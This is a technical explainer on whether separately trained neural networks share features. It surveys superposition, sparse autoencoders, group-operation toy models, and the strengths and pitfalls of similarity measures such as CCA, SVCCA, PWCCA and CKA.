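# Measuring feature and representation universality across neural networks

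## What it means for two networks to share features

Universality is the claim that separately trained neural networks learn the same features, representations or mechanisms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them by many small corrections. Two runs that differ only in that random starting point (the seed) end with different weights, but if universality holds, the two networks still share features, representations or mechanisms.

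Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, brought the term "universality" into interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. Much of the field's usefulness depends on whether universality holds. They argued that if it is true in a strong sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Whether a safety check built on one model works on its successor also depends on universality.

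### Layers and the activation matrix

A network processes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and passes it through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

An activation matrix records the responses of all D units in one layer of a network to N inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) denotes this matrix R. Each of its N rows gives the position of one input in a D-dimensional activation space, and each of its D columns gives the responses of one unit across all inputs. Most measures of similarity between representations start from two such matrices, R and R′, recorded from two networks on the same inputs in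 the same order. Matching rows therefore refer to the same input, but unit 17 of one network has no given partner in the other, and the two layers may have different widths.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units. Sometimes the direction is a single unit. In an early layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, they found units that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Another unit in the network is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, in this case cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also traced a unit that responds specifically to cars into the next layer, where its signal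 spread over units that mainly detect dogs.

Superposition now means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In the usual model, the activation vector is a sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a readout of one colour also picks up some of the others, an effect known as interference.

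Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that most are zero on most inputs. For example, two features that are never negative can be stored in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Whenever only one is active, ReLU(h) returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this readout recovers almost all of the features' variance as they become rarer, whereas a purely linear readout never recovers more than half. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this phenomenon in small trained ReLU networks, whose feature directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but left it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

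A polysemantic unit does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic units once a rotation moves them off the unit axes. Not every feature fits on a single line, either. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found the months of the year arranged in a circle in three language models.

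To recover features from superposition, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the reconstruction of an activation vector x is

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ.

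The encoder matrix Wₑ and the offsets b and bₑ determine how strongly each feature i is active. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds when it is active, and the decoder vectors together form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 units, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They examined a dictionary with 4,096 entries most closely.

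An SAE feature is an estimate. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network is really composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues cite a control in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Two SAEs trained on the same network also recover partly different features, so some of the disagreement between two networks' SAE features comes from the SAEs rather than the networks.

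### Why raw coordinates do not line up

Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the layer's activation matrix but doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with D units has D! equivalent orderings, and the seed determines which one a training run produces. Subtracting one network's activation matrix from another's is therefore meaningless, even when the networks are identical except for the order of their units.

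A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can be changed in more ways without affecting its output. Its blocks communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Each block reads the vector through a weight matrix, computes something and adds the result back. If we rotate the whole stream by a matrix Q, apply the same rotation to everything that writes into it, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, each block receives the same input as before and the output stays the same. This holds exactly only if the normalisation steps between blocks just rescale the vector's length, once neighbouring weights have absorbed any per-coordinate factors. Nothing in the architecture therefore ties a given axis of one model's stream to the same axis of another's. Inside a ReLU layer, fewer such changes are possible, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately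 and a general rotation would change its result.

A similarity measure has to ignore such arbitrary differences, and its designer must decide how many. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of transformations that a measure might ignore. Three matter most here. Analysts usually remove shifts and overall scale beforehand by centring and rescaling the columns.

| Family of map | Operation | What stays the same | What may change |
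|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | R → RP, where P reorders columns | Each unit's responses; distances and angles between inputs | The numbering of units |
| Rotation (including reflection) | R → RQ, where QQᵀ = I | Distances and angles between inputs | What any single unit responds to |
| Invertible linear map | R → RA, where A has an inverse | Everything a linear readout can extract | Distances and angles as well |

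Each family contains the one above it. Rotations preserve the arrangement of inputs because they don't change the dot products between pairs of inputs. These dot products form the matrix RRᵀ, and after a rotation Q, (RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ.

Researchers disagree about which family of maps a similarity measure should ignore, and Klabunde and colleagues summarize the two positions. Raghu and colleagues, who devised the similarity score SVCCA, favoured ignoring the widest family, all invertible linear maps, because the next linear layer could undo any of them without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed the rival score CKA, objected that training is sensitive to such maps. They also objected that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, an invertible map can turn any full-rank activation matrix into any other, so a measure that ignores all such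 maps rates every pair of layers as identical. This second objection is decisive for small input sets. With many inputs, the choice depends on whether distances between inputs matter to the question being studied.

Once rotations are allowed, the orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the best one, the Q that minimises ‖RQ − R′‖², which is the summed squared difference between the rotated first matrix and the second. Expanding the square gives ‖R‖² + ‖R′‖² − 2 tr(QᵀRᵀR′), so only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition RᵀR′ = UΣVᵀ factors the matrix into two rotations and a diagonal stretch. The optimum is Q = UVᵀ, at which the trace equals the sum of the singular values. If both matrices have norm 1, the remaining squared distance is 2 minus twice that sum, which is 0 for a perfect fit and 2 for no fit. If the layers have different widths, columns of zeros must be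 added to the narrower one's matrix.

Two unrelated representations can still have a good Procrustes fit. In a space with far more dimensions than points, random points lie nearly at right angles to one another and at nearly equal distances, so a rotation can carry one random cloud almost onto another. Fitting Q on one set of inputs and scoring it on a different set removes most of this effect.

### Four claims under one name

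The third speculative claim in *Zoom In* is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. In AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which are units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal. It also covered only a couple of low-level features, and they left open whether those were typical.

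They also saw that a measurement could mislead, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would correlate strongly over ordinary photographs despite being different features. Later work has used "universality" even more broadly, extending it as far as the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge toward one shared representation as they grow. It helps to separate four claims, each of which would justify stronger conclusions than the one before.

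- **Shared information.** Whatever one can read from the first network's layer, one can also read from the second's. The claim means little until someone fixes the type of readout, because a powerful enough decoder can extract almost anything from a layer that has not discarded the input.
- **Shared geometry.** The two layers agree on which inputs lie close together and which far apart. Up to scale, RRᵀ and R′R′ᵀ match, and a rotation carries one layer onto the other.
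- **Matched features.** Individual features pair off one to one, each active on the same inputs as its partner.
- **Matched function.** Paired features also do the same causal work: suppress or amplify either one, and the behaviour of its network changes in the same way.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Two layers can have identical geometry while their units respond to different things, because a rotation preserves the distances between inputs but mixes the units. Two networks could also have perfectly matched features but represent them at different angles, which would change the distances between inputs. Lan and colleagues hypothesize that even where SAEs on two models learn different features, the spaces those features span may be similar up to rotation.

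Showing that features match in function requires a different kind of experiment. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from mere presence to full explanation. They reserve the upper end for claims backed by interventions that produce a measured change in behaviour, because a network may not use a feature that an observer can describe well. Activation matrices alone cannot provide this evidence, however many inputs they cover.

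### Networks that learn group operations

Small networks trained on exact mathematics offer a rare chance to test these claims against a known answer. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Examples include addition on a clock with 113 hours and the 120 ways to reorder five objects, known as S₅. The network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their product, ab.

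A representation of a group, in a sense unrelated to a network's representations, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every group has a short list of irreducible representations from which all others can be built. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b) for irreducible representations ρ, multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For addition modulo n, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), so choosing a representation amounts to choosing a frequency k.

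In the paper's main S₅ network, two representations, named "sign" and "standard", accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the 120 output scores. Deleting the standard representation's product term from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than uniform guessing. This increase is causal evidence that the network uses the term, and is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

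They then compared networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, plus 50 seeds on S₅. Under weak universality, networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every similarly trained model. In their reading, the weak form held because every network appeared to run the three-step algorithm. The strong form failed because networks with the same architecture and training data could solve the same task with different features. Most S₅ runs learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but others learned more, or learned different ones of dimension four or five. Transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks did, despite having more parameters.

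Later theory explains where the variation comes from. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each unit in a two-layer network with a squared activation function almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). In groups where order does not matter, such as addition modulo n, each unit settles on the representation that is strongest in it at the start of training, and all are equally likely. A very wide layer will therefore contain nearly all the representations whatever the seed, even though the one a given unit learns varies from seed to seed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that one-hidden-layer networks without a trainable input embedding learn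 all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, while networks with more depth or a trainable embedding learn a number that grows only logarithmically with n. Whether networks trained on the same task show strong universality of features can thus depend on their architecture.

Later work has challenged the original evidence for the weak form. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ experiment and found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial one-dimensional case. The units in their networks sorted permutations into cosets, sets such as "all reorderings that put object 5 in first place". Most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and the team could not reproduce the rest. In one intervention, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss, which only the coset account predicts.

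Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had overlooked, and turned their combined explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. The bound reached 95% for 45% of their S₅ networks, while the earlier explanations yielded no useful bound. Whether the remaining 55% work the same way is an open question. The claim that all networks run the same algorithm depends on describing that algorithm correctly, and the three teams described it differently.

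One supposed counterexample to universality weakened when its models were reanalysed. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers learn clock addition by one of two distinct circuits, "Clock" or "Pizza", depending on their attention mechanism. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same trained models and analysed all units of one frequency together instead of one by one. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed the same disc. A network that receives its two inputs side by side, without adding them first, instead formed a torus, a two-dimensional surface like the skin of a doughnut, which here needed four dimensions of activation space. They count disc and torus as one class because the disc is a projection of the torus. This standard is looser than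 any in the table above, because a projection discards dimensions and no rotation or invertible linear map turns one shape into the other.

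## Canonical correlation: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds what two sets of variables have in common. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) traces the idea to Camille Jordan in 1875 and Harold Hotelling in 1936. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced its use for comparing neural networks. Applied to two layers, CCA tests whether they share information that a linear readout can recover.

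### From two layers to one score

The calculation starts from the two activation matrices R and R′, with the mean of each column subtracted. A list of weights w mixes the units of the first layer into a single signal Rw, which has one value per input, and weights w′ do the same for the second layer. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can reach:

ρ₁ = max corr(Rw, R′w′), over all w and w′.

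The second pair of weights maximises the same correlation, but each new signal must be uncorrelated with the earlier signal from its own layer. The third pair must be uncorrelated with the first two, and so on until the narrower layer, with D units, has no directions left. This gives D correlations between 0 and 1, in descending order. The usual score is their mean, (1/D) Σ ρᵢ, though some researchers average the squares.

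For example, take three uncorrelated signals a, b and c with equal variance. The two units of one layer carry a and b, and the two units of another carry a + b and c. No unit in the first layer correlates above 0.71 with a unit in the second. CCA finds that both layers contain a + b, so ρ₁ = 1. The remaining signals, a − b in the first layer and c in the second, are uncorrelated, so ρ₂ = 0 and the score is 0.5.

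A single matrix factorisation yields all the pairs. If Q and Q′ are matrices with orthonormal columns that span the same spaces as the columns of R and R′, the canonical correlations are the singular values of QᵀQ′. They are also the cosines of the angles between the two spaces. The correlations depend only on these spaces, so replacing R with RA for any invertible matrix A leaves them unchanged.

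The paired directions are not matched features, because CCA finds at most D of them and requires them to be uncorrelated, whereas a layer in superposition represents more than D features, some of which occur together. When several correlations are equal, their directions are also not unique, because any rotation among them fits equally well.

### SVCCA and its threshold

Many directions in a layer hardly vary from input to input, yet plain CCA gives them the same weight as the directions that vary most. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) removes them first. The singular value decomposition R = USVᵀ splits the layer into uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance, with each variance proportional to the squared singular value sᵢ². SVCCA keeps the fewest leading directions that explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. It then runs CCA between the two reduced layers and averages the correlations,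 dividing their sum by the number of directions kept in the smaller reduced layer.

This step gives up some of CCA's invariance. An invertible map can stretch a weak direction until it passes the threshold, or shrink a strong one until it drops out. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list SVCCA as invariant only to rotations, shifts and overall scale. Raghu and colleagues saw this effect in their own networks with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel. This should leave a CCA score at exactly 1, but the SVCCA score was slightly lower because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

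The threshold can dominate the result. Suppose two layers of 100 units share ten directions exactly, and these carry 90% of each layer's variance. The other 90 directions split the remaining 10% equally and have no counterpart in the other layer. With plenty of inputs, the scores are:

| Variance kept | Directions kept in each layer | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 55 | 0.18 |
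| 99% | 91 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.10 |

Published scores use different conventions. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, uses the 99% rule. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) reduces each representation to ten dimensions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) keeps 99% but replaces the mean with a sum of transformed correlations, which has no upper limit. The original paper is also ambiguous, because the formula in its appendix sums singular values instead of their squares. In the example above, applying the 99% rule with that formula would keep 99 directions instead of 91.

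### What Raghu and colleagues found

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They did this from two random seeds and used SVCCA to find the directions the two runs had in common. Then they projected a layer of 512 units onto the top k of these directions, without retraining, and measured accuracy. With k = 25, the network was nearly as accurate as with the full layer. Keeping randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, took many more units to reach the same accuracy.

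Because this is an intervention, it supports a stronger claim than the similarity score does, namely that a few directions common to both seeds are enough for the task. It does not show that a second network was needed to find them, because both baselines used individual units, and the leading principal components of one network might have done as well.

Across seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so. A convolutional network and a residual network were most alike in their lower layers. When the team compared each layer during training with its own final state, the lower layers settled first, so they saved computation by freezing layers from the bottom up during training.

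### PWCCA weights the directions

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) argued in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* that a plain mean over all directions understates similarity. They found that many directions in a layer kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off, while those that settled early remained stable, and they concluded that the unsettled directions were noise.

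Their alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), weights each correlation by how much of the layer it accounts for. With hᵢ for the i-th canonical signal of the first layer, scaled to length 1, and rⱼ for the activations of unit j, the score is

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, rⱼ⟩|.

One test used synthetic layers of 200 units and 2,000 inputs. The layers shared between 20 and 199 signal dimensions, with weak independent noise in the rest. As the number of shared dimensions fell, the plain mean of the canonical correlations dropped steeply, while PWCCA barely changed and SVCCA was in between.

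PWCCA's weights come from the first layer alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score. Rotating the first layer can also change the score, because it changes the dot products with that layer's units and therefore the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns the formula into the R² of a linear regression, which is the share of the first layer's variance that the second layer predicts.

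Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as 1 − PWCCA. They trained five networks on the true labels and five on one fixed set of random labels, which the networks could only memorise. In early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, and the memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels. Even among the networks trained on true labels, distances in later layers stayed well above zero.

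Wider networks were also more alike. As width increased 28-fold, the distance between networks trained from different seeds fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. Distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 across pairs of networks, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity might predict accuracy without a validation set. Since wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, the correlation does not show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same width.

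Their control with untrained networks matters more for universality. In that control, distances fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so the untrained networks already had a similarity of about 0.33 to 0.37. Only similarity above that level can count as evidence of shared learning.

In a larger sweep, 200 networks with the same architecture fell into five clusters that corresponded to learning rate. An earlier experiment that deleted units and measured the damage had found nearly the same clusters, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of PWCCA. The similarity between two networks can therefore depend on a training setting as well as on the data.

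### What a high score establishes

If every canonical correlation is 1, each retained direction of the narrower layer is an exact linear function of the other layer's activations on the inputs tested. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) also interpret scores below 1 in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They consider assigning random target values to the inputs and fitting the best linear readout of those targets from each layer. For layers of equal width, the normalised agreement between the two readouts, averaged over targets, equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

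An average over random targets is weak evidence about any particular one. If one direction out of 500 has no counterpart in the other network, the score falls by only 0.002, even if a safety monitor reads that direction.

Two layers can also score highly when only one can be fully predicted from the other. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer A with 50 dimensions and a layer C with 200, of which 50 match A and 150 carry other useful information. The average covers only 50 directions, the smaller number, so the score is 1 even though A lacks most of what C contains. They suggest that the singular value step can expose such cases, but the difference appears in the numbers of retained directions, 50 and 200, which the averaged score does not show.

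The most serious limitation comes from the invariance. The readouts in Harvey and colleagues' result carry no penalty for large weights, so a signal that is weak in one network counts as much as a signal that dominates the other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that two networks that match only in their strongest directions can score the same as two that match only in their weakest. Suppose one of 100 directions carries 90% of the variance in both layers. If the layers share every direction except that one, mean CCA is 0.99, while linear regression, which weights directions by variance, gives 0.10. If they share only that one, mean CCA is 0.01 and linear regression gives 0.90.

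Scale carries information about a trained network. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, which largely determine the distances between inputs. In Transformers trained to translate, they also found consistent differences in scale between attention and feed-forward layers. CCA cannot detect these differences.

### High scores from unrelated data

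With too few inputs, CCA gives substantial correlations even between unrelated representations. Suppose two layers of D = 500 units contain independent Gaussian noise, recorded on N = 2,000 inputs. Every true correlation is zero, but the sample correlations have a mean square of D/N = 0.25. Bykhovskaya and Gorin give their exact distribution. The mean square is 0.25 because the 500 columns of R′ span a 500-dimensional subspace of a 2,000-dimensional space, so projecting a random vector onto that subspace preserves, on average, a quarter of its squared length.

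The plain mean looks worse, at about 0.44, and the largest correlation is about 0.87. For two unrelated layers of 500 units, the approximate scores are:

| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Correlations equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 200 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 500 |

Perfect correlations appear when the two layers together have more units than there are inputs, because two spaces that large must intersect. When each layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the score is 1 for any full-rank data. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) states that the large-sample distribution is the same for Gaussian noise and for other independent noise without extreme outliers.

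Real activations can make this problem worse. Raghu and colleagues treat every position in an image as a separate input when they compare the same convolutional layer across seeds. Neighbouring positions cover overlapping patches, so there are fewer independent inputs than rows.

Truncation reduces the correlation expected by chance, since only the retained directions count. With ten directions per layer and 2,000 inputs, the mean squared correlation expected by chance is 0.005. Researchers can also fit the weights on some inputs and compute the correlations on others, or correct the score for chance, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does. In contrast, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that sampling only a small part of a population lowers the score. This mainly affects comparisons with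 brains, where most neurons go unrecorded.

### Can the scores find the right layer?

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different seeds and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With a useful measure, that should be the layer at the same depth. It was 1.4% of the time with mean CCA, 9.9% with SVCCA and 11.1% with PWCCA, when random guessing would give about 10%. Changing SVCCA's threshold did not help.

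The same measures did well on Transformers. SVCCA found the right layer 76% to 90% of the time and PWCCA 87% to 96%, depending on where in each layer the team recorded activations. Chance agreement may explain part of the contrast with convolutional networks, whose layers differ greatly in size. A larger layer predicts anything better by chance, but the Transformer's layers all had the same width.

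Finding the right layer is a weaker result than showing that two seeds agree closely. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared BERT language models trained from different seeds and found that PWCCA placed one model's seventh layer further from another's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own network. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing seeds, but SVCCA remains in use, including on the weights of sparse autoencoders in *Semantic Convergence* (2025).

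## Centered kernel alignment and its dependence on a few dimensions

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in another. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as an alternative to CCA. CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a single dimension or a handful of unusual inputs can determine the result.

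### From two similarity tables to one number

CCA searches for matching directions in two layers. CKA avoids this search by first comparing the inputs with one another within each network. After centring the columns of R and R′, it computes the dot products between all pairs of inputs, giving K = RRᵀ for the first layer and L = R′R′ᵀ for the second. Both matrices are N × N regardless of layer width, and matching entries refer to the same pair of inputs.

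CKA treats each table as a list of N² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no unit in one layer covaries with any unit in the other.

The numerator has a second form. It equals the trace of RRᵀR′R′ᵀ, and moving the last factor to the front turns this into the trace of R′ᵀRRᵀR′, which is ‖RᵀR′‖². The same step simplifies the denominator:

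CKA = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖).

The entries of RᵀR′ are, up to a factor that cancels, the covariances between units of the first layer and units of the second. Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same result as summing the squared covariances over all pairs of units.

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Using the dot product as the kernel gives linear CKA, the version most researchers use. The main alternative is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), which depends on the distance d between two activation vectors and levels off near zero once they are far apart.

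Rotating a layer leaves its table unchanged, and overall scale cancels in the ratio, so neither affects CKA, but stretching a single direction does. In the earlier example, one layer carried the signals a and b, the other carried a + b and c, and the CCA score was 0.5. Linear CKA is 0.63 because the shared signal a + b has twice the variance of c. If we halve the variance of the a + b unit, CKA drops to 0.5 while CCA stays the same.

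### Recognising the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues preferred CKA mainly because of its results on the layer-matching test described in the previous section. On the convolutional networks, linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, and no CCA variant did much better than guessing.

CKA also identified layers that added little to a network's performance. When a convolutional network was made eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. Classifiers trained on each layer in turn confirmed this result, as they stopped improving before the network's halfway point.

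CKA's advantage over CCA did not extend to Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations at four points in each layer of their translation models, and mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of them. In the residual stream, mean CCA identified the right layer 91% of the time, compared with 74% for linear CKA. CKA with an RBF kernel, which limits the influence of very large distances, reached 98% there at one setting of σ. This may mean that a few large directions were already distorting linear CKA.

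### One shared dimension out of a hundred

Suppose two layers have 100 dimensions each. One dimension is identical in both layers and has variance 100. The other 99 have variance 1 in each layer and are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Assume unlimited data, so that unrelated dimensions have exactly zero covariance.

The matrix of covariances between the layers then has a single nonzero entry, 100, so the numerator of CKA is 100² = 10,000. Each layer's own covariance matrix has one diagonal entry of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, so its squared norm is 10,000 + 99 = 10,099. The denominator is the product of the two matrices' norms, which are equal, so it is also 10,099. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99.

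The normalised Bures similarity is closely related to Procrustes. It is the sum of the singular values of RᵀR′ after scaling both matrices to norm 1, the same sum that determines how well the best rotation fits. Here the only nonzero singular value is 100 and each layer's total variance is 199, so the score is 100/199, or about 0.50. Mean CCA counts one perfect correlation out of 100 and gives 0.01. The scores change places if the layers share the 99 weak dimensions instead of the strong one:

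| What the layers share | Linear CKA | Normalised Bures | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dimension of variance 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| The 99 dimensions of variance 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

These scores are all calculated correctly, but they weight directions differently. CCA weights every direction equally, the Bures score weights each by its variance, and CKA weights each by its squared variance. The square arises because CKA multiplies the entries of K and L, which are already products. Each direction contributes to K in proportion to its variance in the first layer and to L in proportion to its variance in the second, and the numerator multiplies the two contributions.

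In terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions into which a layer's variance splits,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σλ′ⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i of the first layer, and uᵢ lists that component's values over the inputs, scaled to length 1. Without the weights λ and λ′, the numerator would be the sum of the squared canonical correlations.

One shared dimension can produce a high CKA score even when it carries a minority of the layer's variance. If its variance is v and each of the other 99 dimensions has variance 1, CKA is v²/(v² + 99). At v = 30, the shared dimension carries 23% of the variance and CKA is 0.90.

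Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general rule in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They compared a dataset with a copy in which noise of equal variance had replaced one principal component, k. The scores are approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ²/Σλᵢ² and Bures ≈ 1 − λₖ/Σλᵢ.

CKA therefore depends quadratically on the component's variance, while the Bures score depends on it linearly. Both formulas closely matched the scores on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains. In the example above, replacing one weak dimension with noise would lower CKA by 0.0001 and the Bures score by 0.005.

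### Deleting most of a BERT layer

In real networks, weak directions carry useful information. Ding and colleagues took the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the weakest. After each deletion, they measured the distance between what remained and the original layer. They counted a change as detectable once this distance exceeded the typical distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds. They also trained a probe on the remaining components to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probe was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

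| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected a change, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Deleting the weakest components first is the hardest case for CKA because its formula gives them the least weight. The loss of probe accuracy shows that this weighting can understate these components' importance for a given task.

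Ding and colleagues then tested whether representations that were farther apart also differed more in probe accuracy. When the representations differed in how many components had been deleted, the rank correlation was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for PWCCA. When they came from different depths, CKA had the highest correlations on two probing tasks (0.88 and 0.91), followed by Procrustes (0.86 and 0.89) and then PWCCA. Which measure looks best thus depends on the kind of difference one wants to detect, though Procrustes was close to the best on all these tests.

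BERT models trained from different seeds can perform alike on familiar data but differently on unusual data. All three measures did poorly on the harder problem of detecting these differences. Across 100 models that varied in both pretraining and fine-tuning seed, no measure's rank correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.25 on either of two stress tests, one about antonyms and one about numbers.

### Moving a few inputs

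An input whose activation vector lies far from the rest creates a high-variance direction of its own, so CKA can depend on a few inputs just as it can on a few dimensions. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) worked out the effect in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They compared a set of activation vectors with a copy in which some of the vectors had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA approaches a limit that is usually small. If only one vector x out of N moves, the limit is

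CKA → (1/(N − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean squared length) · √d,

where d = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² estimates how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. For a vector of typical length among 10,000 inputs, with d = 100, the limit is 0.001. The other 9,999 vectors are identical in the two sets.

A shift like this need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift, that layer receives the same signals as before. Davari and colleagues showed this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using the activations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. They moved a subset of the activations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and the shifted activations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations of just one image also lowered CKA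 sharply, but they had to be moved very far.

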